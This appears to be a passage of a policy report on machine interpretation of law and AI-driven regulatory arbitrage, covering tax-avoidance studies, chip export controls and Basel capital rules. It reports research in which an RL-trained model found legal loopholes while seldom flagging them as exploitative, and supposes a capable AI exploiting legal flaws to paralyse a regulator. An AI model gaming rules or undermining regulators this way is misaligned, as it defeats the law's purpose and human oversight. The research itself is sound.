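A machine designed only to minimize road accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Lawmakers would have to specify how much they value fast travel, fuel savings and clean air compared with safety. In ordinary lawmaking, they can avoid this by choosing 55 miles per hour without giving a reason, or by telling people to drive reasonably and letting the courts find a balance.

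Whether a machine would allow a model release depends on how it is told to weigh safety against the benefits of release. Suppose that three more months of safety testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that the delay would cost $50 million in lost benefits. If the legislature counts the catastrophe as a loss of $1 trillion, the extra testing is worth $90 million, and the directive would be to wait. If the legislature counts it as $100 billion, the testing is worth only $9 million, and the directive would allow the release. Lawmakers can avoid agreeing on such a figure when they write a standard like "assess and mitigate", but micro-directives would force them to agree on one or leave the choice to the engineers who build the machine.

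Predicting rulings avoids this difficulty where courts have already decided many similar cases. But the machine copies any bias the judges share, and if its predictions became binding, it would have no new rulings to learn from. Regulators could provide new rulings by sending unfamiliar cases to human officials and publishing their decisions for the machine to follow. Nearly every frontier release would probably be unfamiliar, however, so for those releases the machine would mostly prepare cases for officials to decide.

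### One error, repeated

If a single interpreter replaces many judges, its mistakes repeat in every case instead of varying from judge to judge. Suppose that 15 developers' models share a dangerous flaw, and that a separate examiner checks each model, with a one-in-ten chance of missing the flaw. On average, 1.5 models will get through, but at least one examiner will almost certainly catch the flaw. If one machine with the same failure rate checks all 15, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it catches the flaw in every model and a one-in-ten chance that it clears them all. The average number of missed flaws is the same, but there is no second examiner to reveal the error by disagreeing.

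Supporters of machine interpretation can reply that one correction fixes every later decision, and that officials can test a machine, unlike a judge, on thousands of cases before using it. This is a good reply where people can undo mistakes, as with the wording of a notice to job applicants, but a poor one for a decision to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Reasons, appeals and departures from precedent

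Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) argues that legal decisions are legitimate only if a responsible person gives the reasons for them in ordinary language. Pasquale imagines a red-light camera that fines motorists and takes the money straight from their bank accounts, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the result, but the decision still comes from the programmers, who do not have to explain it to anyone. Pasquale does not object to a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and thinks hardly anyone wants a machine to hand down prison sentences. Deciding whether a developer may release a frontier model falls somewhere between these two cases.

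Endicott and Yeung's objection would apply even to a machine that never made a wrong prediction. They imagine an overloaded senior tribunal that could hand its simpler cases to newly qualified lawyers, who would sometimes decide differently from the tribunal, or to a machine that perfectly predicted the tribunal's decisions. Endicott and Yeung prefer the lawyers, because they would hear the arguments and weigh them, while the machine would only simulate the result of doing so. They argue that a government must be able to show that it acts for reasons. They leave open whether a machine tribunal would be acceptable if people could appeal its decisions.

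They also argue that the state must let people run their own lives, so it should not replace wills, votes or marriages with predictions of what people would have wanted. They see no such problem with setting each driver's alcohol limit based on how that person is driving. The argument about running one's own life has little force when the recipient is a company. But the argument about public reasons applies fully, because a clearance affects many people besides the developer that asked for it, and anyone harmed by a release could fairly ask the government why it had allowed it.

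Endicott and Yeung wrote in 2021 about systems that matched patterns in past cases. Leading models can now read both sides' arguments, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's car accident case, and write an explanation of the result. Keydar and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning gives only the impression of an explanation, because it may not describe what produced the decision. A judge's written opinion may also justify a decision made on other grounds. For a company or a member of the public who wants to challenge a decision, it matters more whether an official has adopted the reasons as their own and can reverse the result. EU law goes part of the way by requiring large online platforms to give users reasons for removing posts, add those reasons to a public database and offer a way to complain. A regulator could publish its AI clearances in the same form.

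Another objection is that a good prediction reproduces past law, including its mistakes. In the accident case, GPT-5 applied a Kansas cap on damages that many of the judges resisted, and the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down that cap in 2019. A machine trained on earlier rulings would have kept enforcing it. Weber's *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* examines the unintended consequences of a perfectly predictable legal system.

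A developer deciding whether to release a model would prefer to avoid legal surprises. But courts also use their freedom to respond to harms that nobody foresaw, which are a large part of the worry about frontier AI. A regulator could compromise by letting each clearance expire after, say, six months, or as soon as someone reports a serious new danger. The developer would have certainty until then, and officials could change their minds without punishing the developer for what it had already done.

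### Who should run the interpreter?

A machine whose readings decide what the law requires has much of the power of a court or an agency, so it matters who controls it. If the government runs it, a minister could change the meaning of a statute without a vote by editing the machine's instructions. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all the work of a government department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. It therefore suggests that Congress should have a say in selecting and designing such systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. The government would also probably have to buy the underlying model from one of the companies it regulates, which would limit its independence.

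If the regulated company runs the interpreter, the machine has the best access to the facts, but the company has the strongest incentive to have it approve. It can also be hard for outsiders to check the machine, as Meta's experience illustrates. Meta writes the policy, runs the models that enforce it and created the Oversight Board, which hears appeals from users. In one of the Board's earliest cases, Meta argued that it was irrelevant whether an automated process had removed the post, and that the Board should look only at the outcome. The Board has since made recommendations about enforcement, but Keydar and colleagues say these have mostly concerned human reviewers and only partly addressed the automated systems. They recommend regular audits by an independent body, with public results.

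*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a third arrangement. Gillian Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. Under this scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on price and efficiency, and the government can suspend or revoke their licences if the outcomes fall short.

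Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators mainly because governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, while leaving the details to industry bodies takes value judgments away from elected officials. Competition would encourage private firms to invest in better regulatory technology, such as a machine that issues micro-directives. The government would also have less to supervise, perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

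The scheme depends on having enough customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. Even with 15 frontier developers, three private regulators would have only five customers each. Losing one would cost a regulator about a fifth of its income, which would make it hard to tell a developer that its release was unlawful. The 50,000 employers that need to know what to tell job applicants are a more promising market, since ten regulators could have 5,000 customers each and afford to lose the ones that wanted a lenient reading.

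Government oversight can also fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark use both cases to argue that the government must pay for serious supervision of any private regulator. For a machine interpreter, that would mean employing people who can write difficult test cases, work out the right answers independently and notice when the machine gets them wrong. Those people would need much of the technical skill that is scarce in government, and that scarcity was the reason for using private regulators.

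## Does machine interpretation make regulatory arbitrage easier?

In the break-even example, an illustrative loss of $120 per decision from avoidance was enough to make a detailed code the more expensive form, however often people used it. The real loss depends partly on how much cheaper AI makes regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity to meet the letter of the law, or to fall under a laxer one, while defeating the law's purpose.

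Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor, set out the standard theory of regulatory arbitrage in 2010. As Pollman (2019) explains in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, he defined it as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and the way the law treats it. For example, a company that would be easiest for its owners to control under Delaware law might incorporate in Bermuda to pay less tax, without changing its business. The move makes sense as long as the tax savings exceed the extra cost of the less convenient arrangement.

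Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to remove the price gap it exploits, because traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high until the two prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, shows why regulatory arbitrage does not. Suppose a bank holds a share worth $100, and capital requirements add $1 to the cost of holding it. A derivative contract that gives the bank the same gains and losses adds only 50 cents. However many banks switch to the derivative, the 50-cent difference remains until somebody changes the law. If AI finds such a gap, the gap will stay profitable until lawmakers respond.

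### Which obstacles AI removes

Laws differ in so many ways that one might expect far more arbitrage than there is. Fleischer identified five constraints that hold it back, and Pollman added others, including public approval and the way laws come in bundles. AI affects them unequally:

| Constraint | How it discourages arbitrage | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Anti-avoidance rules let officials disregard a scheme | Little direct effect |
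| Transaction costs | Someone must find the scheme, negotiate it and monitor the other parties | Much cheaper search and drafting, less change in the rest |
| Professional reputation | Lawyers do not want a name for dubious schemes | Weaker if firms consult a model instead |
| Ethics | Some advisers object to defeating a law's purpose | Weaker if firms consult a model instead |
| Politics | Firms need officials' goodwill for later approvals | Little effect |
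| Public approval | Customers and voters may turn against the firm | Weaker if many small schemes go unnoticed |
| Bundled laws | Moving for one law means accepting a place's other laws, workforce and investors | Little effect |

Machine interpretation would make regulatory arbitrage easier mainly by lowering the cost of finding schemes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and that an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each known tax strategy from public sources. At that rate, even copying a scheme costs about $9,000, so a business that would save $5,000 has no reason to try it, but it would if AI cut the cost to $900.

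Fleischer thought that regulatory arbitrage mostly served the rich, the well advised and the politically connected. Cheaper advice would spread it to smaller firms, so more people would escape the law, even if wider access may seem fairer. For AI regulation, this would probably matter most for the many companies that use AI systems, because frontier developers could always afford the lawyers.

Fleischer already considered professional and ethical constraints almost trivial in practice, so weakening them may matter little. The need for public approval has had more effect. In 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because the company had used software elsewhere to evade officials who were investigating it. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal the next year, after accepting new oversight. But Pollman notes that such pressure works only when the public can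 see what a company is doing. Many small firms that each make a minor adjustment on a model's advice will not attract protests.

### Machine-made tax strategies

Tax provides the most direct evidence that models can invent schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected 36 American tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. For each one, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts and a taxpayer's circumstances and goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work as written, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

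One of o1-preview's tax strategies appears to be new. The researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier trace of it. In December 2022 they predicted that AI would one day produce such strategies from the text of the law alone. In their follow-up article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), they say this has now happened.

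The models were worse at recognizing schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked three reasoning models from 2025 whether the result was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. A firm that relied on such a model could pay for a scheme that fails at the first audit, so it would still need an expert to check the plan. That limits how far the price of arbitrage can fall, at least with models of that generation.

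For some taxpayers, however, an arguable scheme is good enough. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis", even if a court later rejects it. Many others hope that nobody will audit them. Merely plausible arguments that take little effort to produce are most useful where enforcement is weak.

### Training a model to score well under 72 sets of rules

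The tax researchers asked for schemes outright, but Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes when told only to do well under a set of rules. They built 72 simulated settings in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 on real rules whose loopholes regulators or companies had later closed, and removed the corrections. They planted loopholes in another 20, and moved those planted loopholes to invented worlds in the last 20.

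They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher reward. Each round had four steps:

- The model read the rules, its role and the scoring system, and wrote several plans in ordinary language.
- A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences and gave the outcome a score.
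- Plans that broke a rule earned nothing, and the others earned more the better they scored.
- Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch, a new rule meant to close it, and added the patch to the text for the next round.

In the 32 historical settings, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the corrections people had actually made. About 91% of the loopholes it found matched a real correction. Without the extra training, the same model matched 53.75% when given the same number of attempts in one batch, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model may have already read about some of these loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents.

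The invented worlds are a partial check on that, because the model cannot have read about them. There it matched 52% of the planted loopholes after training, and 61% from a single batch of attempts without training. So the model can find loopholes it has not read about, but training no longer helped. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the design of the invented worlds, which leave little to discover once the main loophole is found. They also trained four other small models, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical corrections. One of the four has 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop.

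The percentages depend on the judgment of the two models that did the simulating and the marking. In a check of 100 matches, the marking model agreed with human reviewers on 93. Still, one plan for buying cheap airline tickets received credit for nine of the ten corrections in its setting, which suggests that a broad plan can match many corrections. The study also does not show whether a real agency or court would have let the plans succeed.

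The model often declined when the researchers asked it directly to identify weaknesses in the rules, much as a cautious lawyer might. It almost never declined when they asked it for the best outcome, although its plans exploited the same sort of weakness. When shown its own loopholes afterwards, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. A company could therefore be given a way round a law without asking for one, and perhaps without noticing.

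Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. A penalty deters only conduct that triggers it, and these plans were designed to stay within the rules. Larger fines under an AI law could have a similar weakness, and could even make a lawful workaround more valuable.

### What happened after the patches

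To see whether patches would eventually close every gap, the researchers extended the training from the usual 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical settings. The system added between 12 and 58 patches to each, and these made avoidance less rewarding. The model's scores mostly peaked in the first half of the run and then fell, and in four of the five settings none of its plans passed the checks in the final round.

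But the model kept finding new loopholes throughout, and many of its later plans reused the old mechanism, reworded to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches limited the number that earned the reward but left the underlying conduct alone. A legislature would make the same mistake if it responded to a dangerous model just below a computing threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. A machine wrote the patches in the experiment, and experienced drafters might write better ones.

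In one setting, American drug patents, the patches followed the history of the real law. The first matched a reform that Congress enacted in 2003, and the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has considered but not passed. The researchers describe this order as a tendency, and the model may have known the history, but the example shows how lawmakers could use a simulation to find a gap before anyone exploits it.

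### Flaws that nobody has noticed

Finding a flaw that every lawyer has missed is harder than recovering known loopholes. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies this harder task. The name comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a weakness that defenders do not yet know about. The paper defines a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw that disrupts government or society immediately, without a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to repair.

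The main example is Australian. Since 1901 the constitution has barred citizens of other countries from parliament. In 2017, without any change in the law, people realized that several members held a second citizenship, sometimes through foreign laws they had never looked into. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. A company or a capable AI system might exploit a similar legal flaw to paralyse a regulator and stop an investigation, rather than to save money, which makes this a different threat from tax planning.

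Sadler and Sherburn tested models on flaws that lawyers had planted in statutes, which avoided having to search for real ones. Each lawyer took a statute, chose a clause that much of it depended on, and made a small change that looked harmless but broke something important. One change narrowed a few definitions so that conduct the act should have prohibited became lawful. Models read the original and altered versions and had to explain the flaw.

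Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 10%, with a 95% margin of error of ±13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margins overlap so much that the ranking means little. The percentages would fit a set of as few as nine puzzles, which would help explain the wide margins. All six models date from around spring 2025, so the scores are an early baseline and a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

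The gap between 10% on the puzzles and 61% in the simulations comes largely from the tasks. Each puzzle had one correct answer, which required following a definition to the duties that relied on it. In the simulations, the model made many attempts, and any of them could match any item on a list. Avoidance in practice resembles the simulations in one respect, because a firm needs to find only one way round a law, while the drafters have to find them all.

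### Where firms might step outside the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply this way of thinking to the EU's AI Act. They cite estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost as much as €400,000, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. A firm facing both figures has reason to respect the letter of the Act and to look for ways of reducing what the letter requires. The researchers sort the possible ways into three groups:

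| What the firm tries to change | Parts of the AI Act concerned | Earlier example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law applies at all | The definition of an AI system, and the link to the EU market | Seed producers used radiation to make crops that escaped rules on genetic modification |
| Whether an exemption applies | Scientific research and open-source release | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
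| Which category applies | The type of AI, its level of risk, and the firm's role as supplier or user | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, with looser environmental rules |

The strategies in the table are mostly predictions. The researchers found little documented avoidance of the Act, because it was new, and they note that courts may rule some of the strategies out. Some of the conduct may also be what the legislature wanted. For example, a company that publishes its model as open source to qualify for the exemption may still give others something useful.

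Much of the avoidance in the taxonomy happens at the provisions that decide whether a firm has the law's main duties, so replacing detailed duties with broad standards would not prevent it. For example, the obligation to mitigate systemic risk is a broad standard and would be hard to satisfy by a trick, but a developer whose model stays outside the systemic-risk category never has to satisfy it. Lawmakers would also need to write the boundaries of the law as standards to prevent this kind of avoidance.

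Vague boundaries also create openings for arbitrage, because a firm can argue for whichever meaning suits it. Yew and colleagues point to the open-source exemption, which depends on licence terms that the Act does not define precisely. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) gives a rough sense of how common such wording is. It reports that Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, most often vague expressions such as "reasonable timeframe". An ambiguity is only a possible loophole, though, and a regulator can exploit a vague word as easily as a firm can.

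### Moving to another jurisdiction

A firm can also keep its conduct the same and change which country's law governs it. Pollman gives several examples from technology. After Ireland tightened its tax law, Apple moved its arrangements to Jersey. After litigation in the Netherlands, the file-sharing service Kazaa passed to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook moved 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish office to its American one, where privacy law was less strict.

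Finding the most favourable jurisdiction used to require advisers in each one. A model that can read the laws of a hundred countries could compare them for a small fraction of the price. Murray (2026) describes in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* how economics and technology had already brought such calculations from offshore finance into the core of ordinary compliance. Murray argues that this undermines society's ability to manage risks collectively.

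A company that finds a more favourable law in another country still has to move there. A frontier developer that left California for a country with no AI law would leave behind much of its workforce, its investors and its data centres. These ties do less to deter small software companies, such as Kazaa, which have less to move.

Lawmakers can reduce the benefit of moving by basing duties on where a company's systems are sold or used instead of where the company is located. The AI Act covers suppliers outside the EU if they sell there or if people in the EU use what their systems produce, and its preamble cites preventing circumvention as a reason. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, but it cannot avoid the European threshold while keeping its European customers. Facebook's change fits this pattern, since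 it moved only users whom the European law was not mainly meant to protect.

Governments could go further and adopt the same law everywhere. Firms would then gain nothing by moving, and they would have more certainty because they would have fewer laws to learn. But getting governments to agree would be difficult, and any country that stayed out could profit by attracting firms that wanted to leave the others.

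### Anti-avoidance rules and purposive interpretation

An anti-avoidance rule is a broad provision that lets officials or courts disregard arrangements made to escape a law's purpose. In American tax law the idea goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer moved shares through a company that existed for less than a week. Every step followed the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court denied the tax benefit because the company had no business purpose. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) notes that the same line of cases also protects taxpayers, since wanting to pay less tax is not by itself a reason to deny a benefit. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010.

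Lawmakers could add a similar provision to an AI law, letting the regulator treat a model as covered if the developer's arrangements avoided the duties without making the model less dangerous. The European Commission can already do this in part, because it can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Honest firms pay for that protection too, because they can no longer rely entirely on the text. The break-even example can be used to estimate how much. After AI, advice cost $150 per decision under the code and $250 under the standard, and avoidance added $120 to the cost of the code. Suppose an anti-avoidance rule stopped all the avoidance, but one firm in ten then needed a further $250 opinion on whether the rule might apply to it. That would add an average of $25, so each decision would cost $175 under the code, $75 less than under the standard. The code would then break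 even at 120,000 decisions, whereas with the avoidance it never would. If four firms in ten needed the opinion, each decision would cost $250 under the code, the same as under the standard.

Lawmakers can keep that share low by publishing examples of ordinary arrangements that the rule does not cover. The number of schemes is a harder problem. If AI lets thousands of firms each devise a slightly different scheme, officials have to judge the schemes one at a time, and firms may keep using them while they wait for a decision.

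Courts can achieve something similar without a special provision by reading each rule in light of its purpose. This makes more of the law uncertain, because any clause might mean something other than what it appears to mean. It also helps less when a law has several purposes. Yew and colleagues identify two in the text of the AI Act, protecting people from harm and promoting innovation. If a company reorganizes its work as research to qualify for the exemption, one purpose might count against it and the other in its favour.

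Partnoy suggests that judgments about arbitrage should consider people's intent, including whether they reasonably believed they deserved the better treatment. That would spare firms that use an exemption in good faith. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why AI could weaken such a test. A manager who asks a model only for the cheapest lawful way to release a product may receive a plan that defeats the law's purpose, even though nobody in the company intended that. A test based on a scheme's effects would avoid this problem, but it would also catch firms that didn't mean to defeat the law's purpose.

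### Disclosure and testing before enactment

Disclosure duties make firms reveal how they are using the law, without changing its text. American taxpayers must report transactions that are the same as, or substantially similar to, those on the tax authority's list. Officials can then decide whether to challenge a scheme or close the loophole. A comparable duty for AI could require developers to tell the regulator when a model narrowly avoids a regulatory category, and why.

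A disclosure rule reduces legal certainty less than an anti-avoidance rule does, because disclosure does not make the arrangement unlawful. Firms still have to decide what is "substantially similar", and a firm that reports a scheme knows that officials may soon change the law. AI also creates a gap in rules that require professional advisers to report certain schemes they help to design, because a scheme that comes from a model may have no adviser to report it.

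Lawmakers can use the same tools before a bill becomes law. Sadler and Sherburn told the models in their test to act as reviewers for the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a proposed rule to see what it exploits. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the US tax authority but published only five.

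Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that searches for tax loopholes. They translated selected tax and company laws of several countries into a formal model, and a program then tried thousands of ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them. All the arrangements they compared involved the same business in the same countries, so a well-designed tax system should have left the company with roughly the same profit each time, but some arrangements were far more profitable than others. They then counted which provisions the best arrangements relied on and found two Dutch provisions that had been part of a notorious avoidance scheme used until about 2020.

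The method measures Fleischer's gap by holding the economic substance fixed and looking for differences in legal treatment. It would be harder to use on an AI safety bill. Tax researchers can calculate profit, but nobody can yet compare the danger of two models as precisely, so a program would struggle to detect when the law treats equally dangerous models differently. The prototype also relied on people to translate the law, and it looked for a scheme they already knew.

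Testing also produces false alarms, so Liu and colleagues describe their model's output as hypotheses that experts must verify. If a lawyer needed two hours to check each of the 312 ambiguities in the Greek laws, the work would take about four months. Paying for these checks still has an advantage over every other remedy, because correcting a law before enactment doesn't create uncertainty for people who already rely on it.

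The advantage drafters get from testing a bill first ends when the law takes effect. A bill tested in 2026 may apply in 2028, when firms will have better models than the drafters had. Officials would then need to keep testing and amending the law, and each amendment would shorten the time firms could rely on the existing text. Lawmakers could limit this uncertainty by announcing amendments on a fixed date each year, but a dangerous loophole might then stay open for months.

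## Could law and avoidance drive each other into ever greater complexity?

Closing a loophole usually makes a law longer, and the added text may contain new loopholes. If firms and officials keep responding to each other, the law can grow with every round, although neither side wants it to. AI could speed up this complexity arms race by making loopholes easier to find and patches easier to write.

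### How the cycle works

The cycle usually starts because lawmakers cannot directly measure what worries them:

1. Lawmakers write a rule about something measurable that stands in for the harm, such as the amount of computation used in training.
2. A firm finds a way to keep what it wants while staying outside the rule.
3. Officials notice and add a condition, definition or threshold that covers the new arrangement.
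4. The longer rule has more boundaries for firms to work around, and everyone else has more to read.

As with tax schemes, cheaper legal work can make a workaround profitable, though legal work is not always the main cost. Suppose that escaping a rule is worth $5 million to a firm, that lawyers charge $1 million to find a workaround, and that changing the product to use it costs $4.5 million. The workaround costs $5.5 million, so the firm complies. If AI cuts the legal work to $100,000, the total falls to $4.6 million and the workaround becomes profitable.

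A patch ends the cycle if it removes the gain or makes every remaining workaround too expensive. If it blocks only one route to the same gain, as many patches did in Liu and colleagues' simulations, firms will look for another. The cycle can also stop if lawmakers decide the remaining avoidance is too small to matter, or if an anti-avoidance rule covers schemes nobody has listed.

AI therefore matters most for workarounds that exist mainly on paper, such as a new contract or subsidiary. It matters less when a firm has to redesign a physical product, because finding the loophole is a small part of the cost. The best-documented cycle of law and avoidance in AI policy involved a redesigned physical product, and it began without much help from AI.

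### US export controls on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States began to restrict exports to China of chips used to train advanced AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, required a licence for chips that exceeded two limits. One was a total processing performance (TPP) score of 4,800, which roughly measures how many operations a chip can perform per second. The other was on the speed at which chips exchange data with one another.

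Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded by cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). These chips were legal, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS came to believe such chips could train AI models almost as well as the banned ones.

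In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed limit and added a limit based on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes density as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. CSET thinks officials wanted the 1,600 threshold because a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Without the density condition, that threshold would also have covered older chips that officials did not want to restrict.

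The new measure gave chipmakers a new way to avoid the controls, which was to make a chip larger. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. At 400 square millimetres the density is 5, and the exporter needs only a quicker form of clearance. At 700 square millimetres the density is 2.9, and the chip is free of these controls, although it does the same amount of computing as the other two.

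Nvidia announced three more chips for China the following month. The best known, the H20, had fewer processing cores than the banned H100 but very fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that chipmakers legally shipped more than a million chips that fell just inside the limits, including some from AMD and Intel.

The table continues the history to the present. The January 2026 limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The November limits come from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

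| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 and fast links | Nvidia sold chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Replaced link speed with performance density | Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 |
| December 2024 | Restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips | Nvidia planned a chip with a different kind of memory |
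| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | A new administration said in May that it would not enforce it |
| By May 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | The government approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | China restricted imports of the chips |
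| November 2026 | Required a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total | Firms are still working out what it covers |

The November threshold equals about 570 chips, each at the January limit of 21,000. It counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under it merely by splitting one customer's work between buildings. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could be ordinary compliance or the start of the next workaround, depending on how operators do it.

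Chip rental was the slowest gap to close. When BIS changed the controls in October 2023, it asked for public comments on the problem, and CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips from foreign cloud providers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have largely closed the gap, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, but a working restriction arrived only in November 2026, three years after the warning. The loophole was already well understood and politics caused much of the delay, so a machine that found loopholes faster would not have shortened it by much.

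The law became harder to follow. The October 2023 regulation on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), takes up 60 pages of the government's official journal, although many of those pages reply to comments on the earlier version. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 text, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate exports to be safe. BIS disagreed, but simplified some of the calculations. In May 2026 it still had to publish guidance confirming that a 2023 licence requirement applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, after what Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls industry confusion.

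However, the text did not grow in every round. BIS removed a limit in 2023, loosened the controls in January 2026 and deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November. The latest pause did not come from a rule that closed every loophole, either. Nvidia's interim chief executive said that same November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without giving a reason. A workaround is of little use if the customer's own government blocks the sale. China had already limited imports, and about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

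### Thirty pages of bank regulation became 616

Bank regulators have been through a longer version of this cycle. Since 1988, a committee of central banks and supervisors that meets in Basel has agreed how much capital international banks should have, meaning funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England counted 30 pages in the first agreement, Basel I; 347 in Basel II (2004); and 616 in Basel III (2010).

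Avoidance explains part of the growth. Basel I required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, but it gave almost all loans to companies the same weight. A safe loan needed as much capital as a risky one, so banks had a reason to move safe loans off their books and keep the risky ones. Basel II responded by letting large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which gave them a reason to prefer models that produced low weights. Basel III then raised the requirements and added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk.

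Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail had been useful. Among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, they compared those that failed in the financial crisis with those that survived. The survivors had started with clearly higher leverage ratios. The difference in their risk-weighted ratios, which took far more work to calculate, was not statistically significant. Haldane and Madouros blamed overfitting, in which a formula with many parts fits chance patterns in past data so closely that it predicts new events badly. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues reached a similar result in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), also for the Bank of England.

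The finding covers one crisis and a small group of banks. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) found that simple ratios predicted US bank failures one or two years ahead about as well as risk-weighted ones, but that risk-weighted ratios did better over longer periods. Most countries also had no leverage limit in 2006, so few banks had any reason to game the leverage ratio that predicted so well.

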